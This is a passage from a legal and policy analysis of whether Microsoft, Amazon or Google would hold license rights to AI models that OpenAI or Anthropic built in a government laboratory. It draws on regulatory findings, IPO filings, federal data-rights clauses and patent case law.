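Access to a method is also different from a license to use it. Engineers who help a customer train a model on their company's chips will learn something about how the customer works. The CMA found a good deal of contact between Google and Anthropic in the internal documents it reviewed, and described it as mostly technical and about carrying out the computing and distribution agreements. Google could learn a lot this way without any right to use the knowledge in Gemini. The study does not distinguish access from licensing clearly enough to show whether Amazon or Google had such a right.

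Several passages in the study could describe more than one company. One cloud company regarded its partnership as a "bridge" until its own models became competitive. That could be Amazon, whose Titan models trailed Claude, or Microsoft, which relied on OpenAI's models. Executives at one cloud company agreed that it made no sense to "double-spend" on generative AI. This resembles Nadella's testimony that Microsoft could not afford to build two supercomputers, but the similarity does not establish that the executives worked at Microsoft. In this part of the study, the staff name only Microsoft as claiming rights to continue its partner's work, and they took that remark from a published interview.

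The same caution applies to staff exchanges, which one company called "the primary vehicle" for sharing knowledge about technology. According to Nadella's testimony, Microsoft engineers have worked inside OpenAI. No comparable public evidence shows Amazon or Google engineers working inside Anthropic under a contractual right.

### What Anthropic filed and what it left out

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 made many of its contracts public, but not the ones that would settle what rights Amazon and Google have to its models. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists, by group, the 33 exhibits the company filed with its registration statement on October 26. They include an investors' rights agreement and five financing agreements with Amazon's cloud division, Google and Broadcom, a chip company that leases equipment to Anthropic.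 Another fourteen contracts cover matters such as employee stock plans, office leases, a bank credit agreement and the Broadcom lease. The list contains no cloud services agreement with Amazon or Google, and no agreement to sell Claude on Bedrock or Vertex AI.

Anthropic redacted large parts of the commercial terms in the contracts it filed. The redacted terms include chip prices, the revenue targets that Google's funding depends on, the amounts of computing capacity that Amazon's funding depends on, and several of the prices at which loans convert into shares. For each redaction, Anthropic cites a securities rule that lets a company withhold a term only if it is not material and the company treats it as private or confidential. A license to Claude's weights would be very hard to justify as immaterial, so the redacted parts of the financing agreements are unlikely to contain one. A commercial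 agreement that Anthropic did not file still could.

Securities rules generally let companies leave out contracts made in the ordinary course of business, unless the business substantially depends on them. Anthropic sells through three large clouds and buys computing power from all three, so its lawyers may have concluded that it did not substantially depend on any single agreement. If so, the omission is mild evidence that the resale contracts are fairly ordinary. Anthropic also amended the filing in November, and companies can add exhibits in an amendment.

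The prospectus also leaves Amazon and Google out of the sections on the company's largest holders and its dealings with insiders, because those sections cover holders of voting shares and neither company has any. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) observed in *Adding it Up* that the largest relationships in the document therefore fall outside the parts designed to show related parties. Alphabet, Google's parent, identifies the customer behind one large commitment in its own filings only as "a private company".

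This evidence makes it unlikely, though far from impossible, that Amazon or Google has a license like Microsoft's. The CMA, which could demand documents from both sides, described Amazon's license narrowly, although a right to weights and research would have been obvious to include. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warned investors that its cloud partners might gain insight into its operations and use it to compete. A competitor's contractual right to Claude's weights would be a much more serious risk and the natural one to warn about.

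However, a lack of public information was a poor guide to the terms of the OpenAI partnership, whose 2019 contract came out only because Elon Musk sued. The CMA was looking for influence over Anthropic's business and had no particular reason to explain who could copy a model. Its evidence is also old. When the FTC staff finished their work, public reports put Amazon's investment at $8 billion and Google's at $2.55 billion. By the time of the listing, the totals were about $18 billion and $33 billion. Amazon and Google could have asked for new rights when they invested the additional money, and only the financing part of those deals is public.

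### Shares, loans and further funding

After the offering, Amazon held 14.6 percent of Anthropic and Google held 13.4 percent, all in Class N stock. Class N shares have the same claim on the company's value as ordinary shares but no votes, "except as otherwise required by law", according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The shares generally gain votes only when Amazon or Google sells them to an unaffiliated buyer.

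The financing agreements cap Amazon's ownership at 12 percent and Google's at 14.99 percent, but each investor can waive its own cap, so the caps do little to protect Anthropic. Amazon chose not to waive its cap for the offering, which limited how many of its convertible notes (loans that turn into shares) it could convert. According to *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), the notes have $6.2 billion of principal and convert into about 1.84 billion shares, at roughly $3.37 each. Anthropic issued about 293 million of those shares at the offering and will issue the rest as the cap allows. If all the notes converted, Amazon would own 23.6 percent of Anthropic.

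Amazon's 1.94 billion shares are 14.6 percent of the 13.2 billion outstanding after the offering. That is above a 12 percent cap, but the two percentages probably use different share counts. Cape Fear Advisors count 18.1 billion shares by adding employee stock and other promised shares, and Amazon holds 10.7 percent of that total. The cap may use a similarly broad count.

Both companies have also promised money that Anthropic has to qualify for:

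- Google agreed to provide up to $20 billion through December 2030, subject to revenue targets and to conditions in computing contracts with third parties. It can defer the part that depends on revenue.
- Amazon agreed to provide up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity under their commercial agreements.

Zinner explains that Google's commitment shrinks by up to $10 billion if Google uses an option to buy shares alongside the public offering. Google used the option in full, so about $10 billion should remain. A government contract that pulled researchers and chips away from Anthropic's commercial business could make the revenue targets harder to meet, and Google could then withhold funds without breaking its commitment. This gives Google only a little leverage, because the two companies' remaining commitments total at most $25 billion,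 compared with the $81 billion raised in the offering.

If any of Amazon's loans to Anthropic are still outstanding when they fall due, Amazon can also choose to recover the money by subtracting it from what it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements (a set-off). If those agreements include the one for Bedrock, Amazon might, for instance, keep money it had collected from customers. But Amazon has little reason to want repayment. About $5.2 billion of principal should be left after the first conversion, while the shares those notes turn into were worth roughly $128 billion at the offering price. A set-off would give Amazon no right to a model, because it is only a claim on cash.

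### Whether an investor could block an operating contract

If the government asked Anthropic to run a public laboratory, Amazon and Google could not vote the contract down. Managers and directors ordinarily decide whether to sign contracts, and the two companies' shares carry no votes on directors. The law gives holders of Class N stock a vote mainly on changes to the rights of the shares themselves, which an operating contract would not require.

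Anthropic says its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company, generally elects and removes a majority of the directors. A company organized by the seven co-founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters put to stockholders, including the election of the remaining directors. The founders and the directors elected by the trust could refuse a government contract, whereas Amazon and Google would have to persuade them to refuse it.

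An investor could also have a contractual veto. The evidence that Google has no such veto is fairly good. In November 2024, after reviewing many internal documents, the CMA found that the computing, distribution and funding agreements gave Google no material influence over Anthropic's commercial policy, for example by requiring Google's consent to a course of action. That finding predates Google's 2026 financing agreement.

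The CMA never decided whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic, because Anthropic's UK revenue was below £70 million and the two companies' combined market share was too small for the agency to have jurisdiction. Amazon maintained throughout that it had no such influence. The full decision lists Amazon's rights to consult and to raise concerns, and then an item that is entirely blacked out.

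The CMA's earlier summary of the decision, issued under the same title, probably shows what that item was. In the summary, the list continues with Amazon's right to hear first about any potential change of control over Anthropic, with time to make a counteroffer. Those words are missing from the same place in the full text. At least some of the redactions therefore seem to cover Amazon's rights as a possible buyer of Anthropic rather than its use of Claude.

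An operating contract would not change Anthropic's ownership, so it would not trigger this right. A government attempt to buy the company might have triggered it, and Amazon could then have made a competing bid. Investors often lose such rights when a company lists its shares, so Amazon may have lost this one in November 2026.

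## Whether a cloud partner's license would cover a model made in a government facility

Training a model on government land and government machines would not in itself exclude the model from a cloud partner's license. A license covers the technology defined in the contract, and that definition usually depends on who owns a model, who made it and when, and rarely on where the computers are. Even if the government owned the building, the chips and the power supply, the facility's operator might have promised the resulting model to someone else years earlier.

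The definitions now in force between the developers and their cloud partners are secret, and a missing definition can make a published term almost useless. For example, according to GeekWire's *Filings*, a "Mandatory Funding Event" would force Amazon to buy the rest of its OpenAI shares within five business days, but the public filing omits the event's definition.

Without the real definitions, the best approach is to try different wordings on different kinds of model. Three cases cover most of what a government laboratory might make:

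- Model A is a fine-tuned version of a model that the company already sells. Staff take the finished weights and train them further on government data, such as intelligence reports.
- Model B is a new model. Company staff train it from the beginning on government machines, using the company's code and methods.
- Model C comes from a separate operating entity, which uses government code and data and none of the company's weights.

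### How a few words change the result

The definitions in this table are illustrative and don't come from real contracts. "Developer" means OpenAI or Anthropic. The Model A column deals only with the tuned version, because the license in every row would cover the original weights Model A started from, assuming the developer already licenses them to the partner.

| Illustrative definition of the licensed models | Model A | Model B | Model C |
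|---|---|---|---|
| The models named in Schedule 1 | Doubtful | Not covered | Not covered |
| All models that the Developer owns, now or in future | Covered if the company owns the tuned version | Covered if the company owns it | Not covered |
| All models that the Developer or its Affiliates own or control, now or in future | Covered if the company may license it to others | Covered if the company may license it to others | Covered only if the operator is an affiliate and may license it |
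| All models that the Developer develops, alone or with others, whoever owns them | Covered | Covered | Not covered unless the company helps to build it |
| The same, except models made for a single customer | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Microsoft has had both narrow and broad licenses to OpenAI's models. A 2020 license concerned one named model, GPT-3, and GeekWire reports that one of Microsoft's lawyers treated it in court as a separate milestone in the partnership. The current license covers "models and products through 2032", which includes models that OpenAI has yet to make.

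In technology licenses, a company usually "controls" something if it can license it to others without breaking a promise to a third party. Under that definition, an operating contract could take Model B out of the cloud partner's license by forbidding the developer to license it to anyone. A careful cloud partner would notice this and might have made the developer promise not to sign such a contract.

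The words "whoever owns them" create a different problem, because a company cannot license property that belongs to someone else. If the government owned Model B, the company's promise would give the cloud partner no rights in it, but the company would have broken that promise and could owe damages.

"Affiliates" usually means companies that control the developer, companies that it controls, and companies under the same control. If the developer ran the government facility through a wholly owned subsidiary, as Honeywell does at Sandia, that subsidiary would almost certainly qualify. Anthropic already uses a subsidiary for some of its obligations, including leasing equipment from Broadcom, Rijo reports. A subsidiary that had not signed the cloud contract would not be bound by it, but its parent might have promised to make it comply.

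The case would be harder if the company's founders set up a separate organization to run the laboratory. Anthropic's October 2026 filing provided for the co-founders' company to receive 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters just before the share offering closed, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust would choose most of the directors. Suppose the founders then created a nonprofit to run the government's laboratory. The nonprofit might count as an affiliate of Anthropic if the cloud contract defined control by votes, but probably not if it defined control as the power to choose most of the board.

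### What the law protects in a set of weights

A contract ordinarily binds only the parties that sign it, and the government did not sign OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. To enforce its license against the government, Microsoft would need a right in the model itself that survived the transfer. Whether Microsoft could have such a right depends partly on what kind of intellectual property the weights are, and lawyers doubt that copyright covers them.

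Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* describes a model as two files, a short one that runs the model and a much larger one that holds the weights. Programmers write the short file, so copyright can protect it as code. The weights fit copyright badly because a training program sets billions of numbers without a person choosing any of them, and American copyright requires a human author and a little creativity. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the Supreme Court held that the work of compiling a telephone directory did not entitle its listings to copyright. By the same reasoning, the weights of a model that cost a billion dollars to train might not be protected by copyright.

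The best counterargument is that weights are like compiled software. A compiler automatically turns a programmer's code into machine instructions, and American courts protect the instructions as well as the code. But the comparison is weaker than it first appears, because compiled instructions translate what the programmer wrote, while weights mostly reflect patterns in training data that other people wrote.

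Trade secret law fits model weights better than copyright does. It can protect almost any information that is valuable because it is not generally known, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. According to Law360's *The Pros And Cons Of Protecting AI As Trade Secrets* (2024), that includes purely mathematical material and model weights. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) likewise matches copyright to code and trade secrecy to weights. *How to protect an AI trained model* (2026), by the French law firm Dreyfus, says that a trained model does not qualify for Europe's special right in databases. The United States has no such right.

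Doubt about whether a model's weights can be copyrighted helps the government against a cloud partner when the model changes hands. Under American copyright law, a signed non-exclusive license generally survives a later sale of the copyright. If Model B's weights had a copyright and OpenAI transferred it to the government, Microsoft could argue that its earlier license still applied. Trade secret law has no equally clear rule. Microsoft would have to show that the government obtained the weights by improper means or through a breach of confidence, which would be difficult if OpenAI's own staff had made the model in the government's facility under contract.

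It also leaves the government more dependent on secrecy. If someone published the weights of Model B, the government might have no copyright with which to stop others from copying them. Mondaq's *Can You Keep an AI Secret* lists threats to this secrecy, including attacks that extract secrets from AI systems and safety rules that may require disclosure. *The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights*, in the Indian legal publication The Leaflet, calls contract drafting the last real line of defense. That is close to true for a company with a cloud partner, but overstated for a laboratory that can classify its work and control who enters.

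### A right to use and a right to receive a copy

A contract can license every model a developer makes to a cloud partner but provide access only through the developer's servers, because a license does not by itself oblige anyone to hand over the model's weights. A contract can also require the developer to deliver the weights, along with the code and instructions for running them.

Microsoft has probably had both a license to OpenAI's models and a right of access to them. Altman's text message to Musk shows that Microsoft received a copy of GPT-3 in 2020. In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft described Microsoft's "exclusive license and access to intellectual property", which suggests that it had access in addition to the license. They did not explain whether access meant copies of new models, permission to inspect them, or both.

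Delivery matters more for weights than for most licensed property. A licensee cannot run a model without the file containing its weights, and if the weights have no copyright, anyone who lawfully obtains the file may need no license to run it. A cloud partner that wanted Model B would therefore need to get the file from the laboratory. If the model were classified, OpenAI could not lawfully send it to Microsoft, and a court would not normally order OpenAI to break the law. Microsoft might still get damages from OpenAI.

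A right to use Model B could become valuable again if the government declassified the model, or let the company take a copy out of the facility when the operating contract ended. A cloud partner whose license still covered the model could then ask for a copy.

Amazon's and Google's clouds hold copies of Claude's weights to serve a product that Anthropic sells. No published term requires Anthropic to deliver a model it does not offer on those clouds.

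### Model A: a tuned version of an existing product

Microsoft would have the best claim to the model from which Model A started. If OpenAI tuned one of its commercial models for the government, the original would already fall within Microsoft's license. The October 2025 terms let Microsoft keep its rights to fine-tuning code, so Microsoft could tune its own copy. But Microsoft would lack the government's data, which might account for most of the difference between the two versions.

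The method of tuning could affect who has a claim to the resulting model. Engineers can adjust all of a model's weights, which produces a complete new file that combines the old and new training. They can also leave the weights unchanged and train a small add-on, called an adapter, that changes the model's behavior. A government that kept its adapter in a separate file could show exactly what it had added. That would be much harder if it had adjusted all the weights, because every number in the new file could reflect both stages of training.

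Some AI licenses extend to modified versions of a model. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) describes licenses for downloadable models that restrict using derivative works to train competing models, and others that require users to offer derivatives on the same open terms. These licenses bind the person who downloads and changes a model. With Model A, the developer itself would make the changes, so the cloud partner would need a promise that its license covered the developer's later modifications.

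Microsoft may well have such a promise for ordinary upgrades, since it would otherwise lose its rights whenever OpenAI improved a model. But contracts that support the sale of customized models probably exclude customers' own versions, because a bank would be unlikely to tune a model on its private documents if Microsoft or Amazon could then use the result. The government could claim the same treatment. Microsoft's rights would depend on whether the definition of "models" includes a modification that OpenAI makes for a single customer.

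Amazon could keep using and selling the original Claude, but the published terms give it no obvious claim to a version tuned for the government. Google's claim would be weaker, because its only known right is to distribute Anthropic's models. Each company's rights to the government version would depend on whether its contract defines the models as everything Anthropic makes or only as the versions offered on its cloud.

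### Model B: company staff on government machines

Model B is the most likely product of a government laboratory run by a private developer, and the published terms do not settle whether Microsoft's license would cover it. Microsoft describes the license as one to "OpenAI IP for models and products" and mentions no exception for work that somebody else pays for. If OpenAI kept ownership of Model B, Microsoft could make a good case that the license covered it. Microsoft's case would be weaker if the government took ownership, because the model would no longer be "OpenAI IP" in the ordinary sense.

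Model B would still draw on OpenAI's background technology, such as its architecture and training methods. Microsoft could keep its rights to that technology even if it had no rights to the new weights. It could then use the technology to build a similar model if it had the data, computing power and staff.

The October 2025 terms also let OpenAI "jointly develop some products with third parties", but any of these products it sold through an API had to run only on Azure. Working with an outside partner therefore did not free a product from OpenAI's obligations to Microsoft. The companies dropped the Azure rule in April 2026. They have not explained which products "some" included or whether a government agency would count as a third party.

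Secrecy could prolong Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods. Under the October terms, those rights ran through 2030 unless OpenAI declared AGI and an independent panel verified it sooner. OpenAI probably could not show a classified model to an outside panel without the government's consent. If Model B met the definition of AGI in 2028 and the government kept that secret, Microsoft would keep its research rights through 2030. This assumes that the April amendment left the panel and the research rights in place.

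The definition of "OpenAI IP" would settle most of these questions. It might mean property that OpenAI owns, property that it has the power to license, or everything its employees create. The last definition would be worst for the government, because it would give OpenAI conflicting obligations to Microsoft and to the laboratory.

Anthropic's cloud partners would have less to claim if Anthropic were the operator. The company has committed to putting future generations of its models on Bedrock, and Amazon could argue that Model B was the next generation. Anthropic could answer that a generation means a model it releases to customers. Everything published about these partnerships supports Anthropic's reading, including its announcement that the full Claude Platform would be available directly within Amazon's cloud. That arrangement concerns a product on sale, as do Google's known rights. Amazon's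 claim would depend on the definition of "future generations", and Google's on the list of models available for distribution.

### Model C: a separate entity with its own code

No published term gives any cloud partner a claim to a model that a separate entity builds from government code and data. Microsoft's license is with OpenAI, and an entity that OpenAI neither owns nor controls would not be a party to it. Amazon and Google would be in the same position with Anthropic. Most of the remaining doubt is over whether the definition of "affiliate" would cover the entity if OpenAI or Anthropic sponsored it, lent it managers or appointed its board.

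Hiring could still expose the project to a trade-secret claim. The law usually lets employees take general skills to a new job, but it does not let them take trade secrets, and 200 researchers hired from OpenAI would bring both. OpenAI would be the obvious plaintiff, but Microsoft might also have standing to sue, because the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act counts someone who holds a license in a secret among its owners. Microsoft's claim would be weaker if OpenAI had permitted the entity to use its methods, since Microsoft's license is no longer exclusive.

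The training data could be another problem, because developers often train a new model partly on the output of an existing one, a technique called distillation. An entity could learn a great deal from answers it bought through an API without using any of the company's weights. American law allows people to reverse engineer a product on public sale. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* explains that distillation might be an exception because it copies the learned behavior that makes the original valuable, rather than revealing how a finished product works. A court ruling on this question would matter first to the developer, and would matter to the cloud partner only if the partner's own rights extended to models made by distillation.

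Starting from a downloadable model might not avoid the problem either, because some of these models' licenses restrict what users may build from the model or its outputs. A government that wanted a Model C free of outside license claims would have to keep records of where its code, data and staff came from. It would also lose much of the benefit of hiring a frontier developer, because the quality of the company's next model depends on its existing weights, code and unwritten practices.

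### Methods that return to commercial models

Even if no license covered a government model, what people learned by making it could still reach a cloud partner. Suppose OpenAI's staff in the laboratory found a way to train a model with half the usual computing power. Some would later return to the company or talk to colleagues there, and OpenAI might then use the method in its next commercial model. Microsoft's license would cover that model through 2032, and Microsoft might also have a right to the method if its research rights survived the April amendment.

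This could happen without anyone breaking a contract. To prevent it, the operating contract would have to forbid it, and the government would have to be able to tell a laboratory secret from ordinary professional experience. For instance, the discovery that a certain kind of training data works badly can save a company months of work, yet it can be stated in one sentence. A researcher might act on it years later without thinking of it as a secret.

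If OpenAI could bring back text written by the government model, as well as methods, it could train a commercial model on that text. The commercial model would gain some of the government model's abilities without containing its weights. Microsoft would then have rights in the commercial model, although it had no claim to the government model itself.

Amazon and Google would gain less from a discovery at a laboratory that Anthropic ran. They could sell a better Claude, and Amazon could use it in its own services. No published terms give either company the right to learn how Anthropic made the improvement.

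This return of knowledge weakens exclusivity more than it first seems to, because methods tend to stay useful longer than models. Model B's weights might be out of date within a year, but a better training method could improve every later model the company sold.

### Whether a court would apply a commercial license to secret state work

A government lawyer could object that this reads the contract too literally. Microsoft and OpenAI were making a business deal about products such as Copilot and ChatGPT. They surely did not mean to give Microsoft a share in a secret weapons project, and a judge would be reluctant to read their agreement that way. The judge might never decide the question, because the government can keep secret evidence out of court. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), a dispute over a canceled stealth aircraft, the Supreme Court left the Navy and its contractors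 in the positions they held before the lawsuit because a full trial would have exposed military secrets.

Companies write clauses on later-developed technology to cover things they cannot yet foresee, and courts often enforce the words even when the result would have surprised the people who signed. In 1939 Igor Stravinsky licensed *The Rite of Spring* to Disney for the film *Fantasia*. Disney sold the film on videocassette half a century later, and in 1998 an appeals court held that the license was broad enough to cover the new format. In *Cohen v. Paramount* (1988), another appeals court had held that a license to show a film on television and in theaters did not extend to cassettes. The rulings differed in large part because the licenses were worded differently.

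OpenAI and Microsoft have also explicitly excluded future technology from the license. They limited the first license to "pre-AGI" work, and in 2025 they excluded consumer hardware. They also considered national security customers in the 2025 negotiation, but announced only that those customers could use OpenAI's API on other clouds. A judge could infer that the companies had thought about government work and chosen not to exclude it.

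In July 2017, two years before Microsoft invested, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman sketched a path from research nonprofit to for-profit company to "government project (when: ??)", according to TechYes. The note is poor evidence of what Microsoft understood when it invested, but it makes it harder to argue that nobody could have imagined a government project.

These inferences rely on public summaries, and the actual contract may well cover the question directly. TechYes reports that the 2019 agreement ran to 36 pages, so its successors could easily include an exception for classified or customer-owned work. If they don't, the reply is strong enough that OpenAI could not safely assume a court would excuse it. Microsoft would probably never obtain the weights of a classified Model B through a lawsuit, but it might win damages, so OpenAI would have good reason to settle with Microsoft before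 signing an operating contract.

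## Who owns the work when the government pays for it and a cloud partner already has a claim

Even if a cloud partner's license covered a model made in a public laboratory, the government might have a stronger right to that model. Federal contracts usually give the government broad rights in work it pays for, and the Energy Department's operating contracts normally make the government the owner. The third premise of the argument is that the government's ownership would not defeat the cloud partner's claim. This premise is strong for technology the operator brings into the laboratory, but weaker for a new model the operator trains there.

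### What "unlimited rights" allow

Federal agencies follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) when they buy things, and its Part 27 covers patents, data and copyright. Part 27 defines "data" as recorded information in any form, so model weights, code, training text and written methods all count.

The Department of Energy's *Part 27* (2026), which contains the current wording for civilian agencies, gives the government unlimited rights in data "first produced" under a contract. The government can use, copy, adapt and publish that data for any purpose and let others do the same. If a company trained a model under an ordinary research contract with these terms, the agency could run the model, give it to a rival developer or post the weights online.

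However, unlimited rights do not stop anyone else from using the data. The standard clause, FAR 52.227-14, lets the contractor use and release what it produces unless the contract, export controls or national security law forbids it. A cloud partner with a license to the contractor's new models could then use the same model at the same time as the government. Agencies may restrict what a company does with the data, but they must do so in the contract.

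A right to data also does not guarantee that the government has a copy. Clause 52.227-14 covers who may use the data, and the contract must separately list what the contractor has to deliver. An agency that forgot to order the weights could have unlimited rights in them while only the contractor had a copy. Agencies can guard against this by including another clause that lets them order more data for up to three years after they accept the last delivery.

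Officials are still rewriting these rules. The council in charge of the FAR posted a new Part 27 in September 2025, according to *FAR Overhaul New Model Deviation Text* (2025). Agencies adopted it through "class deviations", which tell staff to follow the new text before the formal regulations change. The Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27* took effect on February 1, 2026. Wiley's *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026) reports that the council formally proposed a new Part 27 on September 18 and that the proposal goes further than the deviations, so the wording could change again.

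The rewrite kept unlimited rights and the main clause's number, but it made one way for the government to secure exclusive use less automatic. Clause 52.227-17 covers "special works", which the government commissions for its own use, and forbids the contractor to use or release the data without permission. The clause still exists, but the rules no longer tell officials to use it, according to the law firm PilieroMazza. Officials must now negotiate the terms of each such contract. The new text's examples of special works include software whose release could harm an agency's mission.

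### Ownership at an Energy Department laboratory

The Energy Department's standard terms for operating contracts give the government more than unlimited rights. *Rights in data-facilities* (970.5227-1, 2024) gives it ownership of all technical data and software that the operator first produces under the contract. Officials can inspect this material, have it delivered and make the operator leave a copy at the site. The operator can't claim copyright without permission, and the department's lawyers can direct the operator to claim copyright and transfer it to the government.

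Model weights would fall within this clause, although it is less clear whether they count as software or technical data. The clause defines software as instructions that make a computer do something, along with the source code and algorithms behind them. Weights are numbers that a program reads, so they look more like a database, which the clause treats as technical data when its contents are technical. The distinction hardly matters for a new model because the government owns both.

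The same clause lets the operator use the data it first produces "for its private purposes" after supplying the government with the data the contract requires. Security rules and other contract terms can limit this right. The basic clause excludes only one technology by name, uranium enrichment. If OpenAI trained an unclassified Model B from scratch on government machines, it could therefore build the model into ChatGPT unless the contract prohibited it. The government would own Model B, but Microsoft might gain rights in the resulting product through its license from OpenAI.

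It is less certain whether "private purposes" would let OpenAI license Model B itself to Microsoft. OpenAI could argue that it would, because software companies normally sell and license technology. The strongest evidence against that reading is a companion clause, 970.5227-2, *Rights in data-technology transfer* (2024), for laboratories with a mission to move their work into industry. Under this clause, an operator that wants to commercialize its software or data can ask to assert copyright in it, and may license it to others once the department agrees. Operators would have little need for that procedure if they could already license the work as part of their private use.

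The technology transfer clause would be a poor choice for a laboratory that wanted to keep its models private. The clause requires the department to refuse copyright permission when releasing the material would harm national security. But while an operator with permission is selling its work, the government's license doesn't let it distribute copies to the public. The operator can also release software under an open-source license after notifying the program that paid for it. If the program doesn't reply within two weeks, the operator may assert copyright and release the software. An operator might therefore be able to publish an unclassified model without the program's approval, if the model counted as software.

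The military uses different rules, under which the contractor generally keeps ownership. In the March 2023 version of the main clause on technical data, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Rights in Technical Data* (2023), the contractor grants the government a "nonexclusive, irrevocable license" whose scope depends on who paid for the work. If the government paid for everything, it gets unlimited rights. If both paid, the government normally gets "government purpose rights" for five years, which cover its own uses but not commercial ones. If the contractor paid for everything, the government gets much narrower rights.

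| Standard clause | Government's right in a new, publicly funded model | What the operator may do with the model by default |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian agencies, FAR 52.227-14 | Unlimited rights | Use it and release it to others |
| Energy Department facilities, 970.5227-1 | Ownership | Use it for private purposes |
| Energy Department technology transfer, 970.5227-2 | Ownership | Use it for private purposes and ask to commercialize it |
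| Defense Department, 252.227-7013 | Unlimited rights under a non-exclusive license | Keep ownership and sell it |

The government's claim would therefore be stronger if the Energy Department owned a national project, as Harris and Harris think likely. If the same staff trained the same model under a standard military contract, the government could do almost anything with it but would not own it. But all four clauses let the operator keep using the model, so none would give the government exclusive control without further terms.

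### Patents and the for-profit operator

A new training method might qualify for a patent, but a set of weights probably would not. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities, other nonprofits and small businesses keep title to inventions they make with federal research money. The government gets a non-exclusive license to use each invention. It can also require the owner to license the invention to others in some circumstances, such as when the owner fails to develop it.

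The act has four main exceptions, in which an agency may take title instead:

- The contractor has no place of business in the United States or is under a foreign government's control.
- The head of the agency finds "exceptional circumstances" in which public title would better serve the act's aims.
- An intelligence authority finds that its security requires it.
- The contract is to run an Energy Department facility devoted mainly to nuclear weapons or naval nuclear propulsion.

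OpenAI and Anthropic would sign as large for-profit companies, so the Bayh-Dole Act would not give them a right to keep their inventions. Most agencies still let large companies keep theirs under a presidential policy from 1983. At the Energy Department, however, two statutes give the government title unless the department waives it. One of them, 42 U.S.C. 2182, covers inventions useful in producing or using nuclear material or atomic energy. An ordinary method for training language models would seldom fall under it.

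The other statute, 42 U.S.C. 5908, matters more for AI because it covers most of the department's non-nuclear research. When someone makes an invention in the course of their work under a contract for that research, title "shall vest in the United States". The statute's definition of inventions includes unpatented discoveries. A government lawyer could argue that a secret training method is such a discovery, which would give the public a stronger claim than the data clauses alone. The argument would be new, and a court might prefer to leave secret know-how to contracts and trade secret law.

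The Energy Department can give up this advantage by waiving title, which it often does to encourage companies to commercialize inventions. It can also waive title in advance for a whole class of work. If the department granted OpenAI such a waiver, OpenAI would own the inventions its staff made in the laboratory, and Microsoft's license might cover them.

Choosing a nonprofit as operator could also weaken the government's title. If the separate entity in Model C were a nonprofit, the Bayh-Dole Act would let it claim title to its inventions unless the department used one of the Act's exceptions. One exception covers laboratories devoted mainly to nuclear weapons, but a general AI laboratory would probably need a finding of exceptional circumstances.

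### Three patent cases on competing claims

When two parties each have a contract for the same future invention, who owns it can depend on a few words in those contracts. John Cadotte, a chemist, worked in the 1970s at the Midwest Research Institute, which had a federal contract to develop membranes for desalinating water. In that contract the institute "agrees to grant and does hereby grant" the government title to the resulting inventions. Cadotte left for FilmTec, a company he had helped found, and assigned it his patent application for a new membrane. FilmTec later sued a competitor, Allied-Signal, for infringing the patent, and Allied-Signal replied that FilmTec had never owned it.

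In *FilmTec v. Allied-Signal* (1991), the appeals court for patent cases agreed that this might be true. It reasoned that when a person "does hereby grant" future inventions, title passes automatically once an invention exists. If Cadotte had made the membrane at the institute, and had given the institute his rights in the same way, the government owned the invention before he signed anything with FilmTec, and he had nothing left to assign.

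Patent law can protect a later buyer who pays for a patent without knowing of an earlier transfer. FilmTec would have had trouble using that defense, because one of its founders had worked under the government contract. The court canceled the preliminary injunction against Allied-Signal and sent the case back to the trial court to determine the facts.

A year later, FilmTec lost the same patent in a case against another competitor, *FilmTec v. Hydranautics* (1992). The appeals court found that Cadotte had conceived the membrane while still at the institute. The statute behind the research contract gave title to the United States, so FilmTec could not enforce the patent. The ruling benefited a rival manufacturer, and nothing in it kept the invention exclusively in public hands.

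*Stanford v. Roche* (2011) involved a researcher, Mark Holodniy, who had signed two conflicting agreements. The agreement on inventions that he signed with Stanford University used the words "I agree to assign". Stanford then sent him to learn a technique at Cetus, a biotechnology company, where he signed a visitor's form with the words "will assign and do hereby assign". He later helped develop a method for measuring HIV in blood, partly with federal money. Stanford patented the method and sued Roche, which had acquired the relevant part of Cetus's business.

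The patent appeals court held that Holodniy had only promised to assign his inventions to Stanford in the future, while he had immediately transferred to Cetus his rights in inventions that did not yet exist. Roche was therefore a co-owner of the patents, and Stanford could not sue it for infringement. Stanford argued that federal funding changed this because the Bayh-Dole Act automatically gave title to the university.

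The Supreme Court rejected that argument 7–2, holding that an invention initially belongs to its inventor and that the act only lets a contractor keep title it has already obtained. The Court contrasted the act with the Energy Department's two statutes, in which Congress had expressly given title to the government. Three justices doubted the distinction between "hereby assign" and "agree to assign", but the majority did not decide the question.

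These cases make the exact wording of the unpublished cloud contracts important for a public AI laboratory. If OpenAI "hereby grants" Microsoft a license to future inventions, the license could take effect as soon as OpenAI owned each one. If OpenAI only agrees to license them later, the government could obtain title first. Microsoft would then mainly have a claim against OpenAI for breaking its promise.

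The government's own clause has a similar weakness. For new work, *Rights in data-facilities* provides only that the government "shall have" ownership. For older private technology, the operator "agrees to and does hereby grant" the government a license, which is almost the wording that helped the government in the FilmTec cases. In *Omni MedSci v. Apple* (2021), the same patent court held that a university rule under which inventions "shall be the property of the University" did not transfer them automatically. A cloud partner could argue that the government, too, received only a promise of ownership.

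The government would have a good claim to inventions covered by 42 U.S.C. 5908, since the statute itself gives it title. OpenAI could not have licensed to Microsoft an invention it never owned. For weights and code, the government would have to rely on the contract. A court might well read "shall have ownership" more generously in a clause that allocates rights between two parties than in a university's general rules. Still, the words "hereby assigns" would be easy to add.

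### Earlier licenses and later owners

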